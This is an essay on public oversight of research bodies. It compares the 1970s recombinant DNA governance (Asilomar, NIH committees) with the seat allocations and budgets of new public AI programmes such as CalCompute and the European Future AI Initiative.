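The closest precedent for the argument about AI research comes from the 1970s, when biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other leading researchers asked colleagues worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments.

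In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with safeguards that matched the danger. A few lawyers spoke and some journalists attended, but nobody represented the public. An NIH committee turned the agreement into guidelines, which the NIH issued in June 1976. These banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory security. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private.

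Local politicians intervened first, in the summer of 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The council appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to study the question. The board heard months of evidence from both sides and recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra precautions. The council agreed in February 1977, about seven months after the halt. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the episode evidently did no lasting damage, and companies may have liked the settled rules.

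Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA but passed none. In December 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, changed who wrote and applied the guidelines by enlarging the national committee from 11 members to 25. At least six members had to be knowledgeable about matters such as law, public policy, the environment or public health. The new members included Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge board; Patricia King, a law professor; and Ray Thornton, a former congressman who later chaired the committee.

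Califano also changed the safety committees at universities and other institutions doing this research. At least 20% of each committee's members had to represent the public and have no other connection with the institution. But the institution still chose these public members, so it could pick a sympathetic local doctor.

Research did slow down in the 1970s, but mostly before the public members arrived. Scientists imposed the first pause on themselves and were largely responsible for the strict rules of 1976. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to go to a British germ warfare laboratory to try to clone the human insulin gene, because the rules required a level of security that it couldn't get at home.

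After the committee grew, it helped to loosen the rules. Early in 1980 the NIH moved most experiments that used a weakened laboratory strain of bacteria, which made up the bulk of the research, to the lowest level of security. Scientists had by then found that the strain survived poorly outside the laboratory. Krimsky and some other members argued for more caution but lost. Without them the committee might have relaxed the rules even faster, but they don't seem to have held back the field. Genentech's human insulin, made in bacteria, reached the US market within four years of Califano's changes.

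The new members' influence is easier to see in what the committee discussed. In the mid-1980s a working group of scientists, lawyers and policy specialists, led by the ethicist LeRoy Walters, drew up questions for anyone who wanted to try gene therapy on people, including how they would choose patients, explain the risks and protect privacy. The committee reviewed researchers' answers in public before the first approved trial began in 1990. Scientists alone might have asked some of these questions, but the scientists who organised Asilomar had deliberately kept the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

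A court caused the longest delay of the 1980s. In 1983 the committee, including its public members, unanimously approved an outdoor test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. Campaigners led by Jeremy Rifkin sued because the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. A federal judge stopped the test in 1984, and the researchers did not run it until 1987. Here too, a legal right gave outsiders more power to stop a project than committee votes did.

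The NIH could enforce the guidelines because it funded so much biology. An institution that took its money for recombinant DNA research had to apply them to all such research, including privately funded work. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval, the NIH withdrew some of his funding. The NIH could only ask companies to comply. Most said they would, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise pass a law.

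### Who gets a seat at the new public AI bodies

California has gone furthest in writing consumer advocates into a public AI body, though only on paper. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), better known as a safety law, also provides for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for AI research. Three people or bodies make the appointments:

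- The state's Secretary of Government Operations appoints eight members: four from universities and national laboratories, and four technical experts.
- The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labour organisations.
- The Senate Rules Committee appoints three from groups such as ethicists, consumer rights advocates and other public interest advocates.

The secretary, who serves under the governor, therefore picks a majority of the members. Labour and public interest members together hold six of the 14 seats, a larger share than the public has on an NIH council. It is uncertain how many would be consumer advocates, because they share three seats with ethicists and others. Companies have no reserved seats, but someone from a company could qualify as a technical expert.

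The consortium would write a report on CalCompute's cost, how to run it and how to decide who may use it, and then dissolve. The consumer advocates would have no further say unless they persuaded the legislature to give them one. The law also requires the consortium to try to place CalCompute within the University of California. Because the university's representatives can sit on the consortium, this creates a milder version of the conflict at CIRM.

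None of this takes effect until the legislature funds it, which it does not appear to have done, so the body on which advocates won seats may never meet. The report is due by 1 January 2027. California's register entry for it, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, lists no filing.

Europe's new AI laboratory has funding, but it is not yet clear who will sit on its governing council. France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as an open, non-profit laboratory for research that pays off too slowly for investors and costs too much for universities. It appears to be the European Frontier AI Initiative under a new name. That project was due to start in the first quarter of 2026, and the laboratory should now open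 in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

The laboratory will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl, have committed €800 million over five years. Participating governments plan to contribute 100 million hours a year on AI chips in public computing centres. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, that would be worth €200 million a year, more than the companies' average of €160 million a year. But Paperjam's *IA* reports that the governments have not settled how much each will contribute.

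Governments should therefore have the leverage to insist on a strong position. They plan to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form in which EU member states must together hold a majority of the votes. It is unclear how this consortium will relate to the laboratory's board, or whether companies that put in money will get seats. AMD would have an interest in which chips the laboratory uses.

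*Frontier AI initiative*, published by CFG, a Brussels think tank that supports the project, recommended a board with "the right mix of technical and political stakeholders" and fewer decisions by consensus. It also argued that a non-profit could avoid the commercial pressure to "release or perish". The proposed mix resembles CERN's and has the same weakness, since neither technical nor political stakeholders represent the people who will use the laboratory's systems or be affected by them.

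The table compares the reserved seats on these bodies.

| Body | Officials | Scientists and technical experts | Companies | Public, patients, workers or consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH advisory council (up to 18 votes) | Attend without a vote | 12 | None | 6 from the general public |
| CERN council (one vote per state) | One delegate per state | One delegate per state | None | None |
| CIRM board in 2004 (29 votes, including the chair and vice-chair) | None | 13 | 4 | 10 patient advocates |
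| National recombinant DNA committee after 1978 (25 votes) | Attend without a vote | Up to 19 | None | At least 6 specialists in law, policy, the environment or public health |
| CalCompute consortium (14 votes, not yet operating) | None | 8 | None | 3 from labour, 3 from ethics, consumer and public interest groups |
| European Future AI Initiative | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Other recent public programmes mostly supply computing power. New York's Empire AI, founded in 2024 with state and private money, is a consortium of universities and research institutions that share its computers, so the users largely run it. An executive order created the US government's Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to science. It is under the energy secretary and has AI companies as partners. Neither programme reserves a prominent place for consumer groups.

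The European Union's RAISE scheme relies more on companies. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral and others have promised researchers resources, which can include models, computing power and software. Donors must show support for science beyond their direct commercial interests. Even so, scientists who build their work around a donated model depend on the donor to keep providing it, which gives the donor some influence over public research without a seat on any council.

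### What public money can buy

Public AI programmes have small budgets compared with AI companies. Anthropic spent about $34.5 billion, or $126 million a day, in the first nine months of 2026, judging by its revenue and operating loss. The table shows how long several public programmes' money would last at that rate, with euros converted at €1 to $1.14.

| Public programme | Money | Days of Anthropic's spending |
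|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative, initial funding | €1 billion | 9 |
| California's first stem cell fund, spent over more than a decade | $3 billion | 24 |
| The EU's planned AI gigafactories, including private money | €30 billion | 271 |
| NIH, one year's budget in the mid-2020s | About $48 billion | 380 |

The comparison is rough because Anthropic's spending includes the cost of serving customers as well as research, and the European figure leaves out the governments' computing time. But even if only a quarter of Anthropic's spending went to research, the European laboratory's initial funding would cover only just over a month of that research.

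The computing time doesn't close the gap. About 11,400 chips running day and night would supply a hundred million chip-hours a year. Elon Musk's xAI had roughly 200,000 chips at one site in Memphis in 2025.

Europe's gigafactories, very large computing centres for AI, would be on a larger scale, but most of the money has not yet been committed. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU intends to invest €10 billion in seven of them. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, put the amount committed at about €1 billion in July, out of a planned €30 billion. Companies would have to supply much of the rest, and would presumably want a say in return.

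A public laboratory can do useful work on a small budget if it doesn't try to match the companies. It could study why models fail, build tests that any regulator can use, or pursue methods that need less computing power. A council with consumer members could steer it towards problems that matter to the public but aren't very profitable, though the council would influence only the laboratory's own research.

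The larger difficulty is that universities followed the NIH's rules and accepted outsiders on their safety committees because refusing would have lost them their funding. Anthropic and OpenAI can decline a European grant and carry on, so conditions on grants won't put a public member on their safety committees. A government would need other leverage, such as its power to regulate or its own purchases of AI.

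The scale of public research is partly a political choice. The United States spends about as much on medical research through the National Institutes of Health as Anthropic would spend in a year at its 2026 rate. A government that spent that much on AI could become a leading developer itself. Its legislature could reserve as many seats as it liked on the research body's council, but would have to decide how to keep the likely recipients of the money from filling them.
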